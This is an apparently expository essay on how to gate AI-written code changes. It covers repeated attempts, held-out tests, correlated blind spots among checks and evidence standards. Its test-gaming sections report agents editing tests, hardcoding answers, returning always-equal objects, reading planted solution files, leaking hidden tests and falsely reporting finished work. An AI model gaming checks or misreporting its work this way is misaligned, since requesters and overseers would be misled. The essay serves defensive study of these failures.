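This applies to an agent that never writes a safe version. Agents keep retrying the tasks that are too hard for them, so a pass on the twentieth try is less trustworthy than a pass on the first. Retrying would do no harm if every try had the same independent chance of being sound.

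Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks on the first try and cannot do the other ten. With one try per task, the gate admits 90 sound changes and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones, so about 0.6% of admitted changes are unsafe. With 20 tries against the same tests, it admits an average of 6.4 unsafe changes, or 6.6% of the total, which makes an admitted change about twelve times as likely to be unsafe.

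In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If all 20 versions contain the same flaw and the tests never vary, they will all pass or all fail, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%. If they amount to only five different approaches, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

These figures also apply only if the agent learns nothing from a failure. If the gate shows which test failed, the agent can aim its next version at that test. If the chance of an unsafe pass started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each try, the chance of at least one unsafe pass in five tries would be 56%, compared with 23% without any learning.

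Automated search can choose a bad version for the same reason. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. On one task, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version from the same search only looked up each visible test program in a table of stored answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it ranked versions by their scores on the visible tests.

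Choosing among several attempts can still improve the work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks. For the seven strongest models, using the hidden grader to pick the best of eight attempts raised the average score by about 14 to 18 points. Using only the visible cases to pick gave about half that gain. But models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, so the visible scores overstated the quality of the work.

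### Measured test gaming

Test gaming, which researchers often call reward hacking, means passing a test without doing what the requester wanted. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it in *ImpossibleBench* with tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the request. Each task had two versions, one with a single wrong expected answer and one with two assertions that contradicted each other.

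The agents could read and edit the tests and received feedback after failed submissions. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contained contradictory assertions, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contained one wrong answer.

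Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave a different answer on the second call, or returned an object that counted as equal to any text. Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the rate:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
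| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| One submission instead of several | The average across models fell from 38% to 33% |
| Read-only tests | Prevented edits to tests, but not other methods |
| Hidden tests | Fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |

Ordinary tests rarely contradict the request this directly, so these rates do not measure how often agents game ordinary tests. Some passes may also have resulted from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 gave an outdated setting priority over its replacement, as the faulty test required, and justified this as backward compatibility.

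Newer models still take shortcuts. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, left the solution and the tests in a directory called `admin` on each of 89 tasks, and automatically recorded whether the agent accessed them:

| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
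| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates misconduct, because the note in the directory described the files but did not forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The middle column is the most relevant to a gate, because a team that knew about a specific weakness could remove it.

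Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all but Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A team therefore cannot apply a model's cheating rate from a benchmark to its own gate. The effect of difficulty is also unclear, because agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks but cheated more on the easier tasks in ImpossibleBench.

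Test gaming can also make a model's ability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust, and even the lowest had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

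METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one example, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. A gate that runs submitted code alongside its secret tests could leak them in the same way.

### Failures without cheating

Most hidden-test failures in these experiments appear to be ordinary mistakes. The SpecBench researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. The paper calls the whole difference between visible and hidden scores a "reward hacking gap", but much of that difference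 comes from poor design.

Cole and colleagues scored any trial zero if deliberate cheating had affected the submitted work. This changed only eight of 2,912 scores, although other trials with cheating had already scored zero. Cheating therefore cannot explain much of the 18-point gap between visible and hidden cases. The model may not be at fault, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, such as in the tests or the environment.

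An agent can also optimise for passing without breaking any rule. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration app.

In six runs without access to the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the tests' code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but in seven of the eleven, the app did some of the library's work, and that part of the library was unused or missing. One run produced no library, although the agent reported that it had finished the job.

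The paper does not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents did not tamper with them. Still, the requester would not get the library that the score implied. The study covers only one task, so it cannot establish how common the problem is, but it does show why a gate should check for what was requested, in this case by disabling part of the library and seeing whether the tests fail.

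### Keeping some checks hidden

A held-out check is one the author cannot see or run while writing the code. It can expose code written to game the tests as well as honest mistakes, so the team does not have to work out the author's intent. For example, a held-out test with the name `../up2/key` would catch an upload function that rejected only names containing `up-private`.

A held-out check is still necessary when agents know it exists. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents tried to reduce a program's error score on a visible set of Quran recitation data, knowing that there was also a held-out set. In all five runs, the score was worse on the held-out data. The run with the best visible score, 0.0075, scored 0.0869 on the held-out data. Another run had a visible score of 0.0441 but did slightly better on the held-out data, at 0.0796, so choosing by visible score would have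 picked the worse program.

Hiding tests also withholds useful information from honest authors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents that could see the tests for earlier features with agents that could not. Seeing the tests raised the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points, partly because they showed the names and conventions that later work had to follow. A sensible compromise is to show the agent the regression tests and hide some of the tests for the new feature.

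Hidden tests can also demand details that the request left out, as the SWE-bench audits found. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two AI judges to identify tasks with such tests and then relaxed the tests. Of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests on those tasks, 61% passed the relaxed version, though some of these may still be wrong.

A held-out check stops being secret once the author learns why it failed. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method for building AI agents in which one model writes tests from a specification and another writes the agent's instructions. The method hides 30% to 60% of the tests from the second model. In production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible for the next attempt. This helps the model fix the fault, but the team must then write new hidden tests.

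The same division of labour works for ordinary code. If someone other than the coding agent writes the tests before the code exists, the tests cannot copy the code's mistakes. However, the test writer may misread the request, and has to choose names and other details in advance for the agent to follow.

### Limits, logs and a final check

Allowing three tries instead of 20 would reduce the chance of an unsafe pass in the earlier example from 64% to 14%, but it would also reject some honest work. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. A team can reject less honest work by limiting only submissions to the held-out checks and letting the agent run the visible tests freely. The limit should apply to the whole task, because otherwise the agent could open a new pull request and start again. An agent that reaches the limit also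 needs a way to pass the problem to a person.

Removing obvious shortcuts may have even less of a downside. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Simple changes to the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks.

The gate should also log every failed attempt and every rerun of unchanged code, because a reviewer who sees only the final pass cannot tell whether it came on the first try or the twentieth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each corrected version a new identity, so that the earlier version's failure stays on record. Storing and reading the log takes work, and a long list of failures does not prove gaming, since an honest agent also fails often on a hard task. The log will also miss any versions the agent tried privately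 against its own copy of the tests.

The most direct remedy for repeated attempts is a fresh check after the author's last edit. If this check also misses 5% of unsafe versions, independently of the earlier tests, the chance that an unsafe version gets through falls from 64% to about 3%. For the upload function, the gate could create neighbouring directories with random names beginning with `up` and try to write to them. This takes extra time, and the gate has to record the names so that an honest author can reproduce a failure. It must use new names for the next submission, or the author could write code that rejects only the old ones.

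Fresh names are less useful against a hostile author. They expose this kind of path error whatever the author intended, but an author who knows that the gate tests file paths can put the flaw elsewhere in the program.

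## How strong is the case when several checks agree?

The calculation for a fresh final check assumed that the check misses unsafe versions independently of the earlier tests. Most gates rely on a similar assumption. The combined strength of several passes depends on how the claim relies on each piece of evidence and on whether the checks tend to miss the same flaws.

### Claims that need every piece of evidence

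Engineers in safety-critical industries often write an assurance case, a document that contains a claim about a system, evidence such as test reports and proofs, and an explicit argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the agent has corrected the upload function so that it compares path components, and the team claims that no upload can end up outside `/srv/up`. One argument for this needs all of the following:

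- a proof that every path the function returns is under `/srv/up`;
- an inspection showing that `/srv/up` contains no symbolic links to other directories;
- a review of the server code showing that it saves each upload only at the returned path;
- attestations linking the proof and the review to the commit that the team is about to merge.

If any of these is missing, the claim does not follow. But the team could also establish the claim by having the operating system block the server from writing anywhere else and testing this restriction on the production machine. Either argument would be enough on its own.

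Doubts add up when a claim needs several pieces of evidence. If each of four items has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 8%. With two alternative arguments, the claim can be false only if both are flawed, so the doubt is no larger than the smaller of the two. These limits hold whether or not the doubts are independent. A more precise figure depends on how independent they are, and Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* proposes different calculations for different degrees of independence.

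### Calculating what the evidence supports

Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, describes a way for software to check this structure. An obligation is a property that must hold after a change. Some obligations follow directly from a piece of evidence, and others follow from inference rules such as:

a ∧ b ⇒ c

This rule establishes c only if both a and b hold. A second rule could establish c another way. To find what a set of evidence supports, the software starts with the obligations the evidence establishes directly, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The result is the closure. The evidence is sufficient if its closure contains every obligation the task requires, and an assurance envelope is the sufficient set that requires the fewest resources.

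In one of Goswami's examples, a system should stop invalid actions. The team needs two pieces of evidence, one showing that the system detects an invalid action and another showing that the result controls whether the action goes ahead. Similarly, a scanner that finds every flaw offers no protection if the gate admits changes regardless of its reports.

Goswami also tried a simpler method that records each link separately, so it treats pieces of evidence that are needed together as if any one were enough. In 135 of 267 evaluations on artificial examples, this method reported support that the evidence did not provide. These were exactly the evaluations that involved evidence needed in combination, so the proportion reflects the mix of examples and does not show how often real teams make this mistake. In 30 of the 135, no selection of the available evidence would have been sufficient, but the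 method still reported that the obligations were met. A gate that worked this way would admit changes when more evidence was needed.

Valid evidence may also not cover a new requirement. In a version of the video game Pong, a new rule required at least half of the ball's speed to be horizontal. Before a repair, the horizontal share was only 0.481, although all 21 existing tests passed. Those tests were good evidence for the old requirements, but the new rule needed separate evidence.

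The main limitation is that Goswami wrote the obligations and rules by hand. A mistaken rule that any path beginning with `/srv/up` is inside `/srv/up` would make the calculation accept the original upload function. Goswami therefore warns against treating a sufficient envelope as a guarantee that the code is correct. The paper also does not test whether the method helps coding agents or reviewers.

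### Three checks on the same changes

A valid argument can still rest on weak evidence. Suppose a team receives 10,000 changes, of which 500 (5%) are unsafe. Tests catch 60% of the unsafe changes, a scan catches 40% and a reviewer catches 50%. Safe changes always pass. All rates in this example are invented.

If the three checks miss changes independently, the share of unsafe changes that gets past all of them is:

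0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12

The gate then admits 60 unsafe changes along with the 9,500 sound ones, so 0.63% of admitted changes are unsafe.

Now suppose that half of the unsafe changes have shallow flaws, which are easy to find, and half have subtle ones:

| Type of flaw | Caught by tests | Caught by scan | Caught by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Subtle | 25% | 5% | 15% |
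| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The averages are the same as before. Within each group, the checks still miss changes independently, so 0.2% of the shallow flaws and 60.6% of the subtle ones get past all three. Overall, 30.4% of unsafe changes get through, and 1.57% of admitted changes are unsafe.

| Stage | Unsafe changes left if all misses are independent | Unsafe changes left with shallow and subtle flaws |
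|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 500 | 500 |
| After tests | 200 | 200 |
| After tests and scan | 120 | 181 |
| After all three | 60 | 152 |

The scan catches 40% of all unsafe changes but only about 9% of those that have passed the tests, because most of the unsafe changes that pass are subtle. A team that measured each check separately would therefore expect 60 unsafe changes to get through, but 152 would.

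The three average rates alone cannot show whether any flawed changes get through. If the checks caught different changes, they might catch all 500 between them. If the scan and the reviewer caught only changes that the tests also caught, 200 would get through. For the same reason, a team cannot simply multiply the effects of a clean scan and an approval on the odds of a flaw. It needs to know how accurately the reviewer judges changes that have passed the scan.

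### Why separate work leads to shared failures

The classic evidence about shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write their own version of the same program and a vote among the outputs decides the answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that the cost of writing every program several times kept it mostly in safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, so people are experimenting with it again.

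The method should bring a large gain if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

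The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. At these rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program written in Virginia failed 323 times, and a program written in California failed on all the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

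Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

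Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it never works. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers replied that the critics had misstated what they did and claimed (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability but no agreement on how much.

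Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programmers who work separately can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

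The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common. For example, suppose 2% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 10,000. The actual rate is 50 in 10,000.

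The same reasoning applies to checks, except that unsafe changes take the place of inputs. Running one AI reviewer twice is like picking two programmers from the same group. Whenever some flaws are harder than others for that reviewer to catch, the second run helps less than it would if the two runs were independent.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods and shows that different methods make joint failures less likely. For two different checks, a covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if both tend to miss the same changes and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. In the worked example, the tests and the scan would both miss 24% of unsafe changes if they were independent. The covariance adds 12.25 percentage points, which gives the 181 changes in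 the table.

When the covariance is negative, the checks together miss fewer unsafe changes than they would if they were independent. Suppose the team replaces the scan with one that catches only 5% of shallow flaws but 75% of subtle ones. The new scan still catches 40% on average, but the share of unsafe changes that gets past all three checks falls from 30.4% to 8.3%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, likewise conclude that the value of a combination depends on how effective each technique is and on how the techniques depend on one another. A team choosing a new check should therefore ask how well it catches the flaws that the existing checks miss.

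### AI systems that check each other

When several AI reviewers check a change, requiring all of them to approve it is safer than following the majority, although it will also reject more sound changes. Suppose three AI reviewers each have the same catch rates as the reviewer in the example, and miss changes independently within each group. If the gate requires all three to approve, it misses about 31% of unsafe changes, compared with 50% for one reviewer. If it follows the majority, it still misses 50%. The majority vote catches 94% of the shallow flaws but only 6% of the subtle ones, because a reviewer who notices a subtle flaw is usually outvoted by the other two.

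AI reviewers from different companies may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The study did not cover code review, so it does not show how often two models overlook the same flaw in a program. But its results are a good reason not to count approvals from three models as three independent checks. Wu and colleagues also warn that models with different names may have learned from the same sources or interpret a request in the same way.

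An AI system that writes both the code and its tests may likewise misread the request once and repeat the mistake in both. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 449 tasks in which AI tools wrote patches and tests, then used the tests to revise the patches. Other tests, which the tools could not see, provided the final judgement:

| Model | Patches that passed the AI-written tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
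|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced a net gain of 22 passing patches for each model, but 14 of Claude's 22 and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests, so most of the extra passes were false. Repeated attempts at a visible test have the same effect.

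These results show that agreement between AI-written code and AI-written tests is often weak evidence that the code is correct, at least with these older models. They do not show how much of the problem comes from a shared misreading of the request, since weak tests would let wrong patches through even if the tests' author had understood it. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to run the same patches against tests from the same model and tests from other models or people. Wu and colleagues call for experiments of this kind.

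### How much two methods overlap

PatchDiff, another audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, checked 877 AI-written patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. It ran all the available developer tests, not just those the benchmark used, and used differential testing to compare the patches with the known fixes.

| Result of the developer tests | Differential testing found a difference | Found no difference | Total |
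|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

The two methods flagged 45 of the same patches, compared with about 20 expected if their results were unrelated. Two methods that respond to wrong patches should agree more often than chance, so this overlap does not show that they share blind spots. It is more useful to know that each method flagged patches that the other did not.

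However, some flagged patches were correct. The PatchDiff study inspected 77 of the 260 patches with differences, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The method also needs a known fix, which a gate does not have.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many wrong patches both methods missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. The estimated total is 68 × 260 / 45, or about 393 wrong patches. The methods flagged 283 patches between them, so they would have missed about 110. This estimate assumes that the methods detect wrong patches independently and that every flag is correct. If some flaws are hard for both methods to detect, the true number is higher. Harmless differences among the 260 make the estimate too high.

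### When more evidence lowers confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two arguments, such as statistical tests and a proof. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model how much the second argument adds to confidence in the claim. In their model, the claim is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Confidence is the probability that an expert assigns to this claim, and doubt is one minus that probability.

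If the tests and the proof each left 10% doubt on their own and the doubts were independent, together they would leave 1%. But the tests depend on a correct oracle and the proof on a correct specification, and someone who misunderstood the requirement could get both wrong. In one example that Littlewood and Wright consider reasonably plausible, a second argument cut the doubt to a third of its original level, which would reduce 10% to about 3%.

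They also found cases in which a second argument that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose 1,000 changes have passed their tests:

- For 900 of them, the specification is strong enough to rule out unsafe code. Of these, 890 are safe.
- For the other 100, the specification is too weak. Only 50 of these are safe.

Of the 1,000 changes, 940 (94%) are safe. Strong specifications are harder to prove, so the agent proves only 267 of the 890 safe changes that have them, and none of the 10 unsafe ones. It proves all 100 changes with weak specifications. Of the 367 proved changes, 317 (86%) are safe. A proof lowers confidence here because proved changes are more likely to have weak specifications. If the team first rejected the weak specifications, every proved change in this example would be safe.

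Littlewood and Wright do not claim that this happens when real experts judge real systems. But AI-written specifications are often too weak, so a gate that counts a proof as evidence without auditing its specification could have this problem.

### CrowdStrike and the missing input

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The incident did not involve AI-generated code, but it shows what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one unnoticed assumption can let a mistake past several checks.

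CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The company's software protects computers using detection rules, which CrowdStrike updates often. In February 2024, it introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for that input. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

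Several checks had passed before this:

| Check | Why it did not reveal the problem |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | Every case used a wildcard for the 21st input |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier releases to customers | Every rule used a wildcard for the 21st input |
| Validation of the new rules | The validator relied on the definition, which said there would be 21 inputs |

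All of these passes were genuine, but the tests and the earlier releases each showed only that the software worked when no rule used the 21st input. Repeating them would have added nothing. The validator did check the rule that caused the crash, but against the definition instead of the software that would run it. A proof likewise misses a mistake in the code when its specification contains the same mistake.

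CrowdStrike then added a build-time check on the number of inputs, a safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and tests that use a specific value for every input. These address the known mistake and similar ones. The company also began releasing new rules in stages, which can limit the harm from a mistake nobody anticipated, as long as the problem shows up on the first machines to receive them.

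### One wrong idea in all five checks

The upload function could pass all five kinds of check because of one wrong assumption, that any path beginning with the text `/srv/up` is inside that directory. The proof, property-based test and scan in the earlier examples could each accept the function on that basis. A sandbox rule based on the same assumption would allow the write to `/srv/up-private/key`. The reviewer would then see a familiar guard and four passing checks, and might well approve the change.

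These five passes provide little more evidence than one would, and a sixth check based on the same idea would also pass. A simple test that tries to overwrite a file in `/srv/up-private` and then checks whether the file has changed would fail at once, because it doesn't rely on anyone's definition of "inside".

A team can look for shared blind spots by collecting changes with known flaws, such as those behind past incidents, and running every check on each one. Most gates don't normally provide this information because they stop at the first failure. With the rates in the worked example, 100 unsafe changes would be enough to notice a problem. About 12 would get past all three checks if the checks were independent, compared with about 30 if the flaws were split into shallow and subtle ones. But the sample should include subtle flaws, which are the least likely to appear in a list of known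 incidents.

This approach cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates, because the rule of three would require far more known unsafe changes than a team could collect. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes a similar argument about programs whose failure could kill people. At the failure rates those programs require, experiments cannot show that separately written versions fail independently, and arguments for simply assuming independence are too weak.

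The table shows which checks can cover gaps left by others, and what has to be true for this to work:

| Gap | Check that can cover it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A proof uses a specification that does not match the request | Human approval | The reviewer compares the specification with the original request |
| A proof relies on a wrong assumption about the compiler or operating system | Tests and sandbox runs | They use the real system and exercise the parts that the proof assumes |
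| Tests leave out an input | Proof | The specification covers that input and does not repeat the tests' mistake |
| Tests ignore a side effect | Sandbox run | The run triggers the effect, and a rule forbids it |
| A sandbox run does not reach some of the code | Vulnerability scan | The scanner reads that code and has a rule for the flaw |
| A sandbox run shows only permitted actions, but the output is wrong | Tests | Someone other than the code's author determined the right answers |
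| A scanner accepts an inadequate safeguard | Tests that simulate attacks | Their oracle checks the harm itself, such as a changed private file |
| A dependency lookup has no entry for a new malicious package | Sandbox run | The harmful code runs, and the sandbox contains it |
| A reviewer overlooks a detail in a long change | Tests and vulnerability scan | They cover that detail |
| None of the automated checks takes account of a fact about the server | Human approval | The reviewer knows the fact and connects it with the change |

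## How much evidence should a given change need?

In the example where three checks shared blind spots, 1.57% of the admitted changes were unsafe. A team might accept that risk for the layout of an internal page but not for the code that checks passwords, where a mistake could do far more harm.

### Comparing expected loss with benefit

Let p be the probability that a change is unsafe, given the evidence so far. Let L be the loss if the team admits an unsafe version, and B the benefit of admitting the change. The expected loss, p × L, is the average loss over many such changes. The team should admit the change if:

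p × L < B

Suppose p is 1.57% and B is $500. If the loss from an unsafe version, L, would be $20,000, the expected loss is about $315, which is less than B, so the team should admit the change. If L would be $2 million, the expected loss is about $31,500, and the team should reject the change. The highest acceptable probability is B divided by L, which is 2.5% in the first case and 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, in the second.

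By the same rule, another check is worth running if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. A check that catches half of the remaining unsafe changes would lower the $315 expected loss by about $157, so it is worth running at $50 but not at $200. If it also rejected 5% of sound changes, each worth $500, its cost would rise by about $25.

For the $2 million change, the same check would cut the expected loss to about $16,000, but the team would still reject the change. The money spent on the check would be wasted, because a check has value only if its result could alter the decision. A check that caught 99% of the remaining unsafe changes would cut the expected loss to about $320, and the team could then admit the change.

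### Where the calculation breaks down

Teams rarely know p. The 1.57% came from invented catch rates, and a real team would have to estimate its own rate from past changes. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 1 in 4,000 would take 12,000 comparable changes without a serious problem, assuming someone would have noticed any problem that occurred. Even a good estimate would be useless against a hostile author, who would choose flaws that the checks miss.

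L is also easy to underestimate. Suppose 99 in 100 failures cost $1,000 and the other one costs $10 million. The average is about $101,000, but a team that has seen 20 failures has an 82% chance of having seen only cheap ones, and may conclude that L is $1,000.

Even with correct figures, the rule can give the wrong answer when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. A company can average its losses over many $20,000 mistakes, but not over one that bankrupts it. The rule also lets a large benefit to the company outweigh an injury to users, who may get none of the benefit. Changes that risk such harm need a minimum amount of evidence, however valuable they are.

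### Standards that grade evidence by harm

Safety standards set minimum requirements for evidence. DO-178C, which aviation regulators accept as a basis for approving airborne software, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. At higher levels, the developer must show that the software meets more objectives and stricter requirements for test coverage (called "structural coverage" in the standard).

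| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

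Statement coverage requires tests to run every statement, and decision coverage requires them to make every decision both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For a rule that accepts an upload only if the path is inside the directory *and* the file is small enough, three tests are enough for MC/DC: one where both conditions hold, one where only the path condition fails, and one where only the size condition fails.

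The original upload function has only one condition, so the tests with `photo.jpg` and `../../etc/passwd` achieve full MC/DC without revealing the flaw. DO-178C reduces this problem by requiring developers to derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and to use coverage to find what those tests missed. Someone other than the author must also verify 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, compared with two of the 26 at Level D. But critics of the previous version, DO-178B, objected that studies had not established the benefit of MC/DC, which is very expensive to achieve.

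A supplement, DO-333, lets formal methods such as proof replace some reviews and tests, but the developer must justify the method and its assumptions. If proof replaces tests, coverage figures no longer reveal gaps, so the developer must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are still necessary. These conditions address weak specifications and mistakes in the trusted base, which also affect proofs of AI-written code.

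The medical-device standard IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. Class C, for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, requires a detailed design for each unit of code. Class A, for software that cannot lead to unacceptable harm, lets developers skip the architecture document and the separate verification of each unit. A safeguard outside the software, such as a hardware limit on a radiation dose, can put the software in a lower class. Similarly, the upload server needs less evidence about its path-checking code if the operating system already blocks writes outside `/srv/up`.

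### Failure rates that testing cannot establish

None of these levels establishes a numerical failure rate for the software. Regulators often want catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is less extravagant than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

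In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

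They make an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. The exception does not apply to a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which fixing bugs had lowered one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend and estimated that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

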